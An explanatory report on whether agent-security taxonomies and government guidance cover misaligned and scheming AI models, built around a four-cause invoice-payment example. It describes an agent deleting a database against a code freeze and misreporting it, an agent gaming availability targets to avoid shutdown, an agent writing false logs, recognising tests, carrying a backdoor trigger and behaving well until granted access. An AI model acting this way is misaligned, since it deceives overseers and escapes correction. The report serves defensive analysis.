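# Do the threat models of the AI agent security industry cover a misaligned model?

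## What it means to treat the model as an adversary

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a goal, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt, carries out any tool call in the reply, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes agents this way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The model's output determines what happens at each turn, and some agents run with little or no human oversight.

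Companies sell products that protect agents, and standards bodies publish lists of the threats agents face. Both draw on computer security, which usually starts with an attacker, a person who wants something and finds a way in. But an agent can also do harm without an attacker, when the model itself pursues something its operator did not want. Whether a defence built against attackers also works against the model depends largely on which parts of the system security engineers decide to trust early in the design.

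### Threat models and trusted components

A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting and from whom, what the adversary can do, and which components the designers trust. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* more loosely, as a form of risk assessment covering the attack and defence sides of whatever is being assessed. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the adversary by position, knowledge of the system, goal and persistence. Chu allows for three positions, all held by someone other than the model: an outsider who can only plant text where the agent will read it, a user with limited legitimate access, or a supplier who can tamper with the model or its tools upstream.

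In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the system's security policy. It may still be untrustworthy, meaning that it could fail. For example, a clerk who alone can sign cheques is trusted even if he is dishonest. Engineers call the set of trusted components the trusted computing base. They build checks around everything outside it and rely on whatever is inside, so where they draw the boundary determines where they put their defensive work.

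Recent papers draw the line between trusted and untrusted components in different places. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) inside the trusted computing base, but also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from outside the model, since the weights then need guarding against tampering and the output needs checking because hostile text may have reached the model. The survey's five classes of adversary include website owners who hide instructions in their pages and insiders with access to the agent's configuration, but not the model itself.

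*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) starts out stricter, treating every model as untrusted until the system has measured it. The measurement works like a fingerprint, and once it is taken, the paper assumes the model behaves as measured. This catches a swapped or altered model file but not a genuine model with unwanted aims, since its fingerprint would be correct.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, leaves the model outside the trusted computing base. It makes no assumption about the model's inherent behaviour, and "neither assumes nor excludes" existing misalignment or planted backdoors. Every security-relevant action the model requests has to pass a reference monitor, a separate piece of software that permits or refuses the action according to a policy. The paper also counts the model as a possible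 attacker of the monitor itself, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests the way an operating system withstands a hostile program. A team worried only about malicious web pages might filter the pages and overlook that requirement.

### The three categories in the US request for information

On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers the new risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, not the flaws that agents share with all software. CAISI sorted the new risks into adversarial attacks, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that threaten security anyway.

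Adversarial attacks use hostile data, which may reach the model in training or in use. The best-known example is prompt injection, an outside attack in which the model follows an attacker's instructions in the text it reads. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST explained in its 2025 taxonomy, so an attacker can put instructions where the designers expected data. Security researchers call the attack *indirect* prompt injection when the text is in a web page, document or email that the agent fetches. An agent is *hijacked* when an attacker diverts it to a task the attacker has chosen.

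A backdoored model has hidden behaviour that someone planted in it, typically tied to a trigger such as a particular word or phrase. The model can seem normal until the trigger appears. NIST warned in the same taxonomy that backdoors can survive fine-tuning and safety training, and that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source code.

The remaining category in NIST's notice covers "uncompromised models", which no attacker has manipulated, poisoned or backdoored but which may still leak secrets, corrupt data or disable a service. The notice's examples are specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives more generally.

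The boundaries between these categories are slightly unclear. The notice groups data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) with adversarial attacks, but NIST's announcement four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, groups it with insecure models. It seems most sensible to count any model with deliberately hidden behaviour as backdoored, however the behaviour got there.

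The uncompromised category also includes more than misaligned models. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers argued that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". When they evaluated 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Their example is an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two.

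An agent that pursues its operator's goal but makes mistakes is unreliable. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such mistakes from misalignment, which it defines as a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended. It may be impossible to tell from a single bad payment whether the agent is mistaken or misaligned, but over many payments, errors will usually vary at random, while an unintended goal will skew payments the same way each time.

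An uncompromised model that pursues aims its operator did not intend is openly misaligned if it does not hide them, and scheming if it conceals them from the people overseeing it. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the testing organisation Apollo Research, compares a schemer to a stock trader who breaks the law for profit and hides the evidence. From outside, a trader who does this well looks as lawful as an honest one, and more effective. A secret aim is hard to measure directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information.

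That makes four cases: outside attack, backdoored model, open misalignment and scheming.

### One payment, four causes

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from an email inbox, matches each to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account, confirms it with an account-checking service, instructs the bank to pay, and writes a log entry. One day it sends $40,000 to the wrong account.

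If the cause is an outside attack, a thief has emailed a PDF invoice in a real supplier's name. Hidden white text on a white background says that the supplier has changed banks, the account check has gone through, and payment should go to a new number. The model follows it. Investigators can find the instruction in the PDF, and the log shows that the agent read the file shortly before it paid. The attack is harder to trace if the hidden text first had the agent save the new number in its long-term memory. Chu points out that the instruction can then be planted in one session and cause harm in another, perhaps weeks later, so that no single session contains evidence of both. The agent's developers are best placed to prevent the loss, since they let a stranger's document change where money goes.

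A backdoored model can enter the wrong account number even when the invoice contains no instruction. The company has downloaded a model that a third party fine-tuned for bookkeeping, and someone along the way has trained it to substitute a certain account number whenever an invoice carries a certain reference code. An accomplice sends an invoice with that code. Afterwards, nothing connects the ordinary-looking invoice in the inbox to the wrong account number in the log. The cause is in the model's weights, so an audit of the agent's memory would find nothing. Whoever trained, distributed or chose the model could have prevented this, but the firm that wrote the agent's other software may have done its job properly.

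With open misalignment, the payment goes wrong without a thief. The model's training rewarded finishing tasks, and the company told the agent to leave no invoice overdue. On the due date, the account check fails for one supplier. The agent finds an old account number in a two-year-old email, pays the $40,000 there, and marks the invoice as settled. It writes in the log that the check failed and that it used the earlier account to meet the deadline, so anyone who reads the log learns what happened. The model's developer and the company were in a position to prevent this. The developer rewarded the wrong thing, and the company set the target and let the agent pay after a failed check.

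That story becomes one of scheming if the agent makes the same payment for the same reason but writes in the log that the check succeeded. A schemer might have a larger aim than an empty inbox, but the mechanics would be similar. Because the suspect model wrote the false log, the evidence has to come from records it could not write, such as the checking service's own history and the bank statement. The developer may have tested for this behaviour and missed it because the model recognised the test and behaved well during it. The company, or a vendor it hires, is then the most likely to stop the payment, but only by relying on something other than the model's account of what it did.

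The four versions look alike on the bank statement. They come apart when one asks which controls would have worked.

| Control | Outside attack | Backdoored model | Open misalignment | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that scans invoices for hidden instructions | May catch the text | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| Fingerprint check on the model file | No help | Catches only later tampering | No help | No help |
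| Person reading the agent's log | May notice the new account | Sees a wrong number without a cause | Finds the reason in writing | Reads a false entry |
| Payment software that refuses any account the checking service has not confirmed | Blocks payment | Blocks payment | Blocks payment | Blocks payment |

The bottom row shows why it is appealing to put restrictions outside the model. A rule that other software enforces on the payment works whatever the reason behind the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this claim for its own design, provided the policy captures what the operator wanted, and verifying that is still an open research problem. For example, the payment rule above would not stop an agent from paying a confirmed supplier for goods nobody ordered.

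The cause of an incident also affects how the company responds. After a prompt injection, the company blocks the sender and changes how the agent handles documents. If the model had a backdoor, the company has to replace it. If the model was openly misaligned, the company has to change the training target or the training itself. If the agent was scheming, the company has to doubt every log entry it wrote.

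### "Insider threat" and "rogue agent"

Security writers often call agents insider threats, but they don't all mean the same thing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes agents as "sophisticated internal adversaries" when discussing attackers who gain influence over an agent and so acquire a capable actor inside the target. This mostly describes a hijacked agent, where the hostile intent is the attacker's, although the agenda also mentions attackers exploiting a model's misaligned objectives. A note adds that the vast majority of the work would also help if a model began behaving as an attacker with nobody directing it.

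Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, apply the related term "insider risk" to misaligned models. Chu uses "agentic insider threat" for an alignment failure with no external adversary. By contrast, Dehghantanha uses "insider" to mean a human who can edit the agent's prompts or read its secrets.

Official definitions do not settle the matter. In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues quote the US National Insider Threat Task Force, whose definition covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an insider need not be malicious. On that wording, a hijacked agent would count as an unwitting insider and a scheming agent as something closer to a witting one. But most of the official frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", and Pistillo and colleagues object that existing insider programmes may therefore not cover AI models of either sort.

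The term "rogue agent" is even looser. The industry uses it for an agent acting outside its purpose, whether an attacker hijacked it or its model is misaligned. A vendor can therefore advertise protection against rogue agents and mean only hijacking, while a buyer worried about misalignment can reasonably assume that it is covered too. Asking whether someone other than the operator wanted the outcome usually helps distinguish the two cases. In the invoice example, someone did in the outside attack and the backdoor, but no one did in the two misaligned versions.

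### Named, defended, tested

It is easy to overstate what a product or standard covers when terms are loose or when a document only mentions a threat, so this report uses three grades of coverage. A threat is *named* if a document mentions it, *defended* if the document assigns a defence to it, and *tested* if the document reports a test of that defence against that threat.

NIST's request for information mentions the uncompromised model in one clause, with examples in parentheses. It then lists mitigations already in use, such as least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), but doesn't match any of them to a category. That is reasonable in a notice meant to ask questions, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) have since summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Still, one listed mitigation, "agent design patterns with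 trusted models", seems to presuppose that at least one model in the system is sound.

Assigning a defence requires specifying a mechanism and where it goes, which the literature often doesn't do. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells, by the part of the agent under threat and the time between planting an attack and the resulting harm. Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because one person did the sorting and the count leaves out commercial products.

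Testing is harder still, because it requires an instance of the threat. Testers can easily create one for prompt injection by writing a malicious document or using a public benchmark such as AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. They can also plant a backdoor. Misalignment has to come from the model itself, so researchers build situations designed to elicit misaligned behavior and watch what the model does.

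OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a defence against scheming. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about a rule against covert actions before acting, and the rate of covert actions across their test situations fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the training made models more aware of being evaluated, which by itself lowers the rate, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. Tests of a spam filter don't have this problem, because spam does not change in response to being tested.

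The grades describe documents, and a product can protect against more than its documents cover. The payment rule in the table would block the scheming agent's $40,000 payment even if the vendor had never considered scheming. A document can also earn different grades for different threats. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names misaligned objectives and proposes a defence meant to work regardless of cause, but the eleven real attacks it analyses in support all involve external adversaries.

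## What industry taxonomies and certification standards name

Teams that build agents can start from a published taxonomy instead of working out every threat themselves. The taxonomy gives each threat a name, a definition and usually some suggested defences. If it has no entry for a model that does harm of its own accord, a team that relies on it will probably miss that threat.

In 2024 the security vendor Trend Micro found no entry for misalignment in a well-known list of ten risks for language models from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Trend Micro used the word broadly, to cover an AI that someone has compromised as well as one that behaves in an unintended way. Several taxonomies have since added misalignment, but they often put it in the same entry as compromise, so readers have to look closely to tell which of the two an entry is about.

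### OWASP's entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats to agents. Most of the definitions involve an attacker who poisons an agent's memory, impersonates a user or tampers with messages between agents. The seventh threat, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", is the only one whose definition excludes an attacker. It covers agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes these strategies from hallucination because they come from the model's reasoning rather than random error.

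Later in the same document, a guide to identifying threats defines the entry differently, as behaviour that occurs when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". This definition involves an attacker, unlike the earlier one, and would make much of the entry a variety of prompt injection.

The five scenarios that follow fit the original definition better, since none of them has an attacker. In one, a trading agent obtains confidential information about a merger and trades on it illegally. In another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down. In a third, an agent pretends to have a vision impairment so that a person it hires will solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). Some of the scenarios are weaker evidence than others. One describes a military drone that treated its operator's abort command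 as an obstacle, but the US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

The guide adds that models may evade safety mechanisms while "maintaining the appearance of compliance". This is close to scheming, so the entry names both open misalignment and scheming.

OWASP also assigns defences to the entry. Some, such as policy restrictions and human confirmation of high-risk actions, can work whatever the model's aims are. Others are meant to detect deception, for example by checking whether the agent behaves consistently or having another model verify its statements. These seem weaker against a capable schemer, which could lie consistently. OWASP describes the threat as at an early stage and reports no tests of these defences.

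A separate entry on untraceable actions recommends that AI-generated logs be cryptographically signed and immutable. A signature proves which agent wrote a log entry and that nobody has changed it since. The false log in the scheming version of the invoice example would pass that check, because the agent that wrote it also signed it.

The list also covers backdoored models, mainly under supply chain compromise, where it recommends signed components, version control and simulated attacks. A signature, like the fingerprint check on a model file, helps only if the backdoor was added after signing.

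### Rogue Agents, the tenth entry in the Top 10

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts. Its tenth entry is Rogue Agents. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, described the entry as a response to agents showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

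The list's own leaders have since described the entry differently. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from the following month, summarises it as "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals, while a more detailed slide describes a rogue agent as "misaligned or compromised". Only the wording with "misaligned" clearly includes the invoice agent that pays an old account to meet a deadline, because nobody has compromised that agent and "malicious" would be an odd word for an agent trying to clear an inbox.

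The entry overlaps with the first one in the list, Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker steers an agent towards the attacker's objectives. Two security vendors' explanations, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* and Snyk's *Rogue agents*, distinguish the entries in almost the same words. Both say that Rogue Agents concerns the loss of behavioural integrity after an agent has begun to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started the divergence. For example, a hidden instruction in a PDF that makes the invoice agent save a thief's account number is a goal hijack, and the agent has become a rogue agent if it keeps paying the thief after someone has deleted the PDF.

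This division is by stage, so it does not separate an outside attack from misalignment. A hijacked agent and a misaligned one can both end up under Rogue Agents. There is a practical case for grouping them, because a company that finds an agent misbehaving needs to stop it before working out why. But the company then needs to know the cause to repair the agent.

LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a version of the list for assessing real systems, gives the entry five controls:

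- immutable, signed logs of all agent actions and tool calls
- restricted zones, with limits on how agents in different zones communicate
- watchdog agents that look for unusual behaviour in other agents
- kill switches and a way to revoke an agent's credentials
- a signed manifest declaring each agent's expected tools and goals, which other software checks before every action

None of these controls depends on finding an injected instruction, so they apply to a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one. Zones and revoked credentials limit an agent regardless of its reasons. A manifest gives less complete protection, as Snyk shows with a fictional agent called Indexer that maintains a company's internal search index. Indexer reads a memo suggesting that documents with few readers have little value. It starts to follow links into files it was never meant to index, and ranks security advisories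 so low that nobody finds them. A manifest would block the extra files because they fall outside the declared inputs, but it could not easily block the bad rankings, which have the same form as good ones. Snyk recommends checking the results in aggregate, for example by regularly searching for the security policy and checking that it still appears.

That check would also catch an agent that had come to prefer popular documents without reading any memo. Snyk lists this kind of drift, in which an agent optimises a measurable stand-in for its real goal, but its worked example starts with a document that someone poisoned. Snyk warns that watchdog agents can drift too, and suggests giving them a narrow task and no power except to raise an alert.

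### Whether the Replit deletion fits

Sotiropoulos and colleagues give one real example of a rogue agent, the "Replit meltdown" of July 2025. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The slides treat the database as Replit's and say that Replit's chief executive accused the agent of lying. The database seems to have belonged to a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product, and he seems to have made the accusation.

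*Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the networking company Cisco's taxonomy, describes what appears to be the same incident. The agent deleted the database during an explicit code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing, and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco classifies this as an agent exceeding its authority "without an attacker or exploit".

So the agent was not compromised, and nothing in either account shows malice, which leaves "misaligned". If the agent hallucinated the task, the deletion looks more like a mistake, which Pistillo and colleagues distinguish from misalignment and which OWASP's 2025 entry excludes. The better evidence for open misalignment is that the agent acted against a clear and repeated instruction to stop. But one incident can't show whether the agent was pursuing something its operator did not want or had lost track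 of the instruction.

The case for concealment is even weaker. It is based on what the agent said afterwards, and the agent could have been wrong about whether a rollback would work without trying to hide anything. To call this scheming, investigators would need some sign that the agent knew a rollback would work, such as a successful test in its records. The incident is a fair example of self-directed action, but these accounts don't support the stronger interpretation in the launch announcement.

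### How vendors restate the entry

Vendors have repeated the entry in several versions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious agents" and doesn't explicitly mention misalignment. The sentence is identical to the one in Sotiropoulos's slides, so the ambiguity comes from OWASP's summary, not from Palo Alto Networks.

Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) narrows the entry to "compromised agents" that may pursue "hidden, deceptive goals". Auth0, which sells login and identity software, discusses rogue agents together with memory poisoning and attributes both to bad data reaching the agent's reasoning. This explanation could lead readers to think that an agent develops hidden goals only after someone has tampered with it. However, the remedies Auth0 proposes, such as giving each agent its own credentials and being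 able to revoke them at once, would restrain an uncompromised model just as well.

Other companies read the entry more broadly. Aikido refers to "compromised or misaligned" agents, as does *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* in the trade publication TechRepublic. Zealynx describes agents that gradually treat more actions as authorised, for instance by drafting messages at first and later sending them, and adds that this can happen without an attacker. PointGuard AI goes furthest, listing "goal drift and scheming" among the patterns the entry covers, along with a cost-cutting agent that deletes production backups because this saves the most money.

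PointGuard AI advertises guardrails and kill switches that contain rogue behaviour "in milliseconds", but it reports no test of this against a scheming agent. The main difficulty with such an agent is detection rather than speed, because a kill switch can only act on an agent already identified as rogue, and a scheming agent tries to avoid being identified.

A vendor's claim to cover all ten OWASP entries is therefore weak evidence that it covers misalignment unless the vendor specifies which version of the tenth entry it means.

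### When the format requires an attacker

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS extends ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Both sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). Security teams like this format because it lets them compare incidents and check which techniques their defences would stop.

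OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a public threat model in ATLAS format. Its *Execution (AML.TA0005)* section covers the tactic of getting an agent to do something harmful. The section has four entries: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, manipulation of the arguments the agent passes to its tools, and commands that bypass the approval system. Each entry has a row for the attack vector, and all four descriptions start with the word "Attacker".

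If OpenClaw's developers wanted to add the invoice agent that pays an old account to meet a deadline, they would have no attacker or attack vector to describe and no injection technique to match it to. They could add a custom entry, but nothing in the form would prompt someone filling it in row by row to think of the case.

The omission affects how people understand the threats that are listed. OpenClaw asks the user to approve commands that are not on an allowlist, and one of the four entries concerns an attacker who disguises a dangerous command to get past this check. A model trying to finish its task could write the same disguised command without any attacker involved. OpenClaw's defence, which unwraps and standardises commands before checking them, should work equally well in both cases. But a user who reads only about attackers might reasonably switch approvals off for an agent that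 never processes outside content.

Part of the defence also treats the model as a trusted component. OpenClaw lists the robustness of leading models among the mitigations for prompt injection. It cites a public contest in 2026 in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected instruction and concealed having done so. OpenClaw also reports that attackers who adapt to a defence still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences. Relying on the model to spot a hostile web page makes some sense, but it gives no protection if the model itself is misaligned.

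MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six types such as spoofing and tampering. An analyst using MAESTRO works through an agent's architecture layer by layer and considers what could go wrong in each. This makes it easier to include a misaligned model, because the analyst can ask what happens if the model fails without first inventing an attacker. But the method also relies more on the analyst's judgment, so two teams that use it on the same agent may disagree about whether to include misalignment.

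### Accidental harm and drift without an instruction

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, covers both attacks by malicious actors and "accidental harms to users due to misaligned agent actions".

But the Forum uses "misaligned" to describe an agent's action, not the model's aims. An action is misaligned if it has serious consequences and falls outside the intended scope. The causes the Forum lists are misaligned instructions, prompt injection and errors that build up over many steps, so a hijacked agent counts as misaligned. The brief then explains three attack vectors, all of them outside attacks: prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools.

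The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that an agent may also do harm while trying to fulfil a harmless request, and that the same layers of defence "may also be relevant" to this. This counts as naming open misalignment. Some of the defences would carry over, particularly limits on tools and data that software outside the model enforces. Scheming does not clearly fit the Forum's scope of malicious actors and accidents, because a model that conceals what it is doing is not an outside actor and its concealment is not accidental. The Forum's members had probably heard of the problem, since OpenAI, a member, had tested its own models for covert actions the year before.

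Cisco's updated taxonomy makes the clearest separation by cause. Its category Agentic Autonomy Failures covers agents that diverge "without an identifiable external instruction", including agents that exceed their authority, agents whose goals drift, and agents that game the measure of their success. If a user, an attacker or a poisoned document redirected the agent, Cisco classifies the behaviour as goal hijacking. Its reason, a sensible one, is that the two need different controls. For autonomy failures it suggests approval gates, fixed stop conditions and independent checks on whether the agent achieved what it reported.

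Because Cisco's rule uses the word "identifiable", a classification under it can only be as reliable as the search for an attacker. An investigator who finds no external instruction may be looking at a misaligned agent, or may have missed an instruction that entered the agent's memory weeks earlier. A backdoored model would probably be put in the same category until someone found the trigger. The rule is still better than an entry for "compromised or misaligned" agents, because it requires the investigator to look for the cause.

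### Chu's criticism of the taxonomies

Chu criticises the usual taxonomies for sorting threats by type of attack, because a designer needs to know which part of the system to protect and when the harm will appear. In one of Chu's examples, OWASP's older list for language models gives the same label to a malicious tool that secretly copied emails and to a flaw that let a project file run code through GitHub Copilot. Chu recommends verifying the tool's manifest for the first and isolating tool output for the second, so a team that relied on the label could easily put its controls in the wrong place.

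Chu objects that attack taxonomies are built around events, such as the arrival of a hostile document, and a misaligned agent may never produce one. Chu therefore adds a class called drift, in which harmful behaviour builds up over time from exposure to biased surroundings and has "no discrete payload". A separate class for dormant threats covers backdoored models.

This is a weakness in a format like ATLAS. It is less true of OWASP's agentic lists, where an entry on misaligned strategies that arise without malicious input does not need an attack event. Chu's comparison leaves those lists out and uses the older OWASP list and ATLAS. Chu's own scheme has some of the same weakness. It sorts every threat by the gap between installing a payload and the resulting harm, so a scheming model that nobody has compromised has no natural place in it. Such a model may have acquired its aims in ordinary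 training, rather than from an attacker or gradually during use.

Chu also argues that a control which reads data from only one layer of an agent has no power against an attack that enters at another, because a payload in one layer leaves the data in the other unchanged. That step seems wrong in general. A backdoor in the invoice agent's weights puts no payload in the tool layer, but payment software that refuses unconfirmed accounts would still block the transfer. The claim holds for controls that search for the payload itself, but not for controls that check actions.

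Chu defines drift as detectable only by monitoring an agent's behaviour over hundreds of sessions, which would mean that no ordinary evaluation before deployment can find it. This is nearly true by definition if the harm comes from what the agent encounters in use, because the harm does not yet exist when developers test the model. But developers could simulate several hundred sessions before release and look for the same gradual change. How much they found would depend on how closely the simulation resembled real use.

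The claim does not extend to alignment failure as a whole. OpenAI and Apollo Research's tests caught o3 acting covertly, so evaluations can detect at least some misaligned behaviour already in a model. Chu's more careful argument about dormant threats is that testers cannot try every possible trigger, because the number is unlimited. Exhaustive testing therefore cannot prove a model clean, though testers may still find a particular trigger. A bad result before deployment is informative, but a good result is much less so, especially when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

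### Grades, and what happens in practice

The table grades the documents by what they name, defend or test. MAESTRO is absent because it is a method. The OpenClaw row covers only its execution threats, and the Cisco row covers only what Cisco describes in its update.

| Document | Outside attack | Backdoored model | Open misalignment | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic threats, 2025 | Defended | Defended | Defended | Defended |
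| OWASP Top 10 for agents, December 2025 | Defended | Defended | Defended, in an entry shared with hijacked agents | Defended, in the same shared entry |
| OpenClaw, in ATLAS format | Tested in part | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | Defended | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Cisco update, 2026 | Named | Not named | Defended | Hinted at, in agents that "quietly" add work |
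| Chu, April 2026 | Defended | Defended | Named | Named |

The only test result in the table is from the contest that OpenClaw cites, and it concerns prompt injection. In the last two columns, "defended" is a generous label for OWASP's lists, because they mostly reuse general controls such as logging and monitoring.

A taxonomy doesn't show whether anyone uses the defences it recommends. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now reference or embed OWASP's agentic threats in their products. This is good evidence of OWASP's influence, but it doesn't show which entries the products address or whether customers turn on the relevant controls.

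Certification could help, because an assessor has to check an agent against the standard's requirements. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos listed AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, among the standards to which OWASP had not yet mapped the Top 10. Such a mapping would only link Top 10 entries to AIUC-1 requirements. If it matched the Rogue Agents entry to a requirement about hijacking, it would look complete without covering a misaligned model.

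LatticeFlow shows more concretely what an assessor might check by breaking the Top 10 into 41 controls and attaching evaluations to some of them, mostly for agents that run on Anthropic's managed platform. Three of the four controls for goal hijack have at least one evaluation. In one evaluation, an automated adversary talks to the agent over many turns and a judge decides whether the agent has been hijacked. Only one of the five controls for rogue agents, the one on audit logs, has an evaluation, and it examines the platform's logs without putting the agent in a situation where it might misbehave.

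The gap extends beyond misalignment, since LatticeFlow has no evaluations for insecure communication between agents. Some checks it lists under other entries cover safeguards that would also limit a misaligned model, such as sandboxes and human approval. The closest it comes to looking for a misaligned model directly is under the entry on exploiting human trust, where it checks whether the platform can detect an agent departing from its approved workflow. That check establishes whether the feature exists, but not how often it would catch an agent trying to hide.

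## What government security guidance says about misaligned agents

Industry bodies, vendors and non-profits wrote the taxonomies above. In 2026 governments also published advice on securing agents, and some of it directly addresses models that misbehave without an attacker.

### The Five Eyes guide

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and with the national cyber security centres of the other three countries. They sort the risks of agents into five groups:

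- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than its task needs or someone steals its identity
- design and configuration risks, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up
- behaviour risks, where an agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable
- structural risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data
- accountability risks, where nobody can tell what caused an action

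The behaviour group includes uncompromised models. The agencies warn of specification gaming and give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. No one attacked this agent and it hid nothing, so it is a case of open misalignment.

The agencies also warn of "strategic deception", in which an AI system gives false information or hides its true capabilities and intentions. For example, an agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it. This amounts to scheming, though the agencies don't use that word. They write that some systems have already demonstrated the capacity for it, but they don't cite a particular experiment.

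The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They explain that designers optimise agents to do well on key tests, so agents learn to adapt to the situation. An agent may even act as if it were being tested when it isn't. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent will behave in use as it did in the vendor's tests.

Each of the five groups has a worked scenario, but the one for behaviour has little to do with these warnings. In it, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

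This agent obeys the wrong person, which checking the user's permissions would fix. That check wouldn't help with the uptime agent, which is working for its legitimate operator. Someone who skimmed the guide for its scenarios would probably conclude that behaviour risks come from people misusing agents.

A reader who searched the guide for "rogue agents" or "insider threat" would miss the passage on deception, because the agencies discuss only compromised agents under those terms. They put "rogue agents" under structural risks, with causes such as credential theft and supply chain tampering. They use "insider threat" for a compromised agent whose legitimate access an attacker exploits.

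### Which recommendations deal with deception

Only one of the guide's recommendations mentions deception by name. It is in an appendix of prerequisites, and advises designing systems to be transparent enough for signs of deception to show. But several others would help against a deceptive agent, whether or not the agencies had one in mind:

- flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour
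- use several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs
- keep agents in environments where they cannot write to logs
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it

Checking reports against system logs, for instance, would expose the scheming version of the invoice agent.

Many other recommendations deal with outside attacks. They include prompt injection filters, authenticated connections between agents, a registry of approved agents and signed instructions. The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". An approved, unmodified model could pass all of these checks and still be deceptive.

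Some measures work in both cases, including least privilege, human approval for high-impact actions, and constraints that the agent cannot override. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

Other advice works only if the model follows it. The agencies recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt, explicit "do-not-do" rules, and having agents consider how far to trust each source of data. They also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Such rules are still worth having, since most agents will follow them most of the time, but they do not protect against an agent that deliberately ignores them.

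The advice on phased deployment has a similar weakness. It recommends giving an agent little access at first, increasing its autonomy as operators become familiar with it, and lowering its trust score if it behaves abnormally. This suits an agent that makes mistakes, because its mistakes will tend to show up early. But a scheming agent that understood this process could behave well until it had the access it wanted. The operators would still have human oversight and could withdraw access, but a clean record would be weaker evidence of the agent's safety than they might think.

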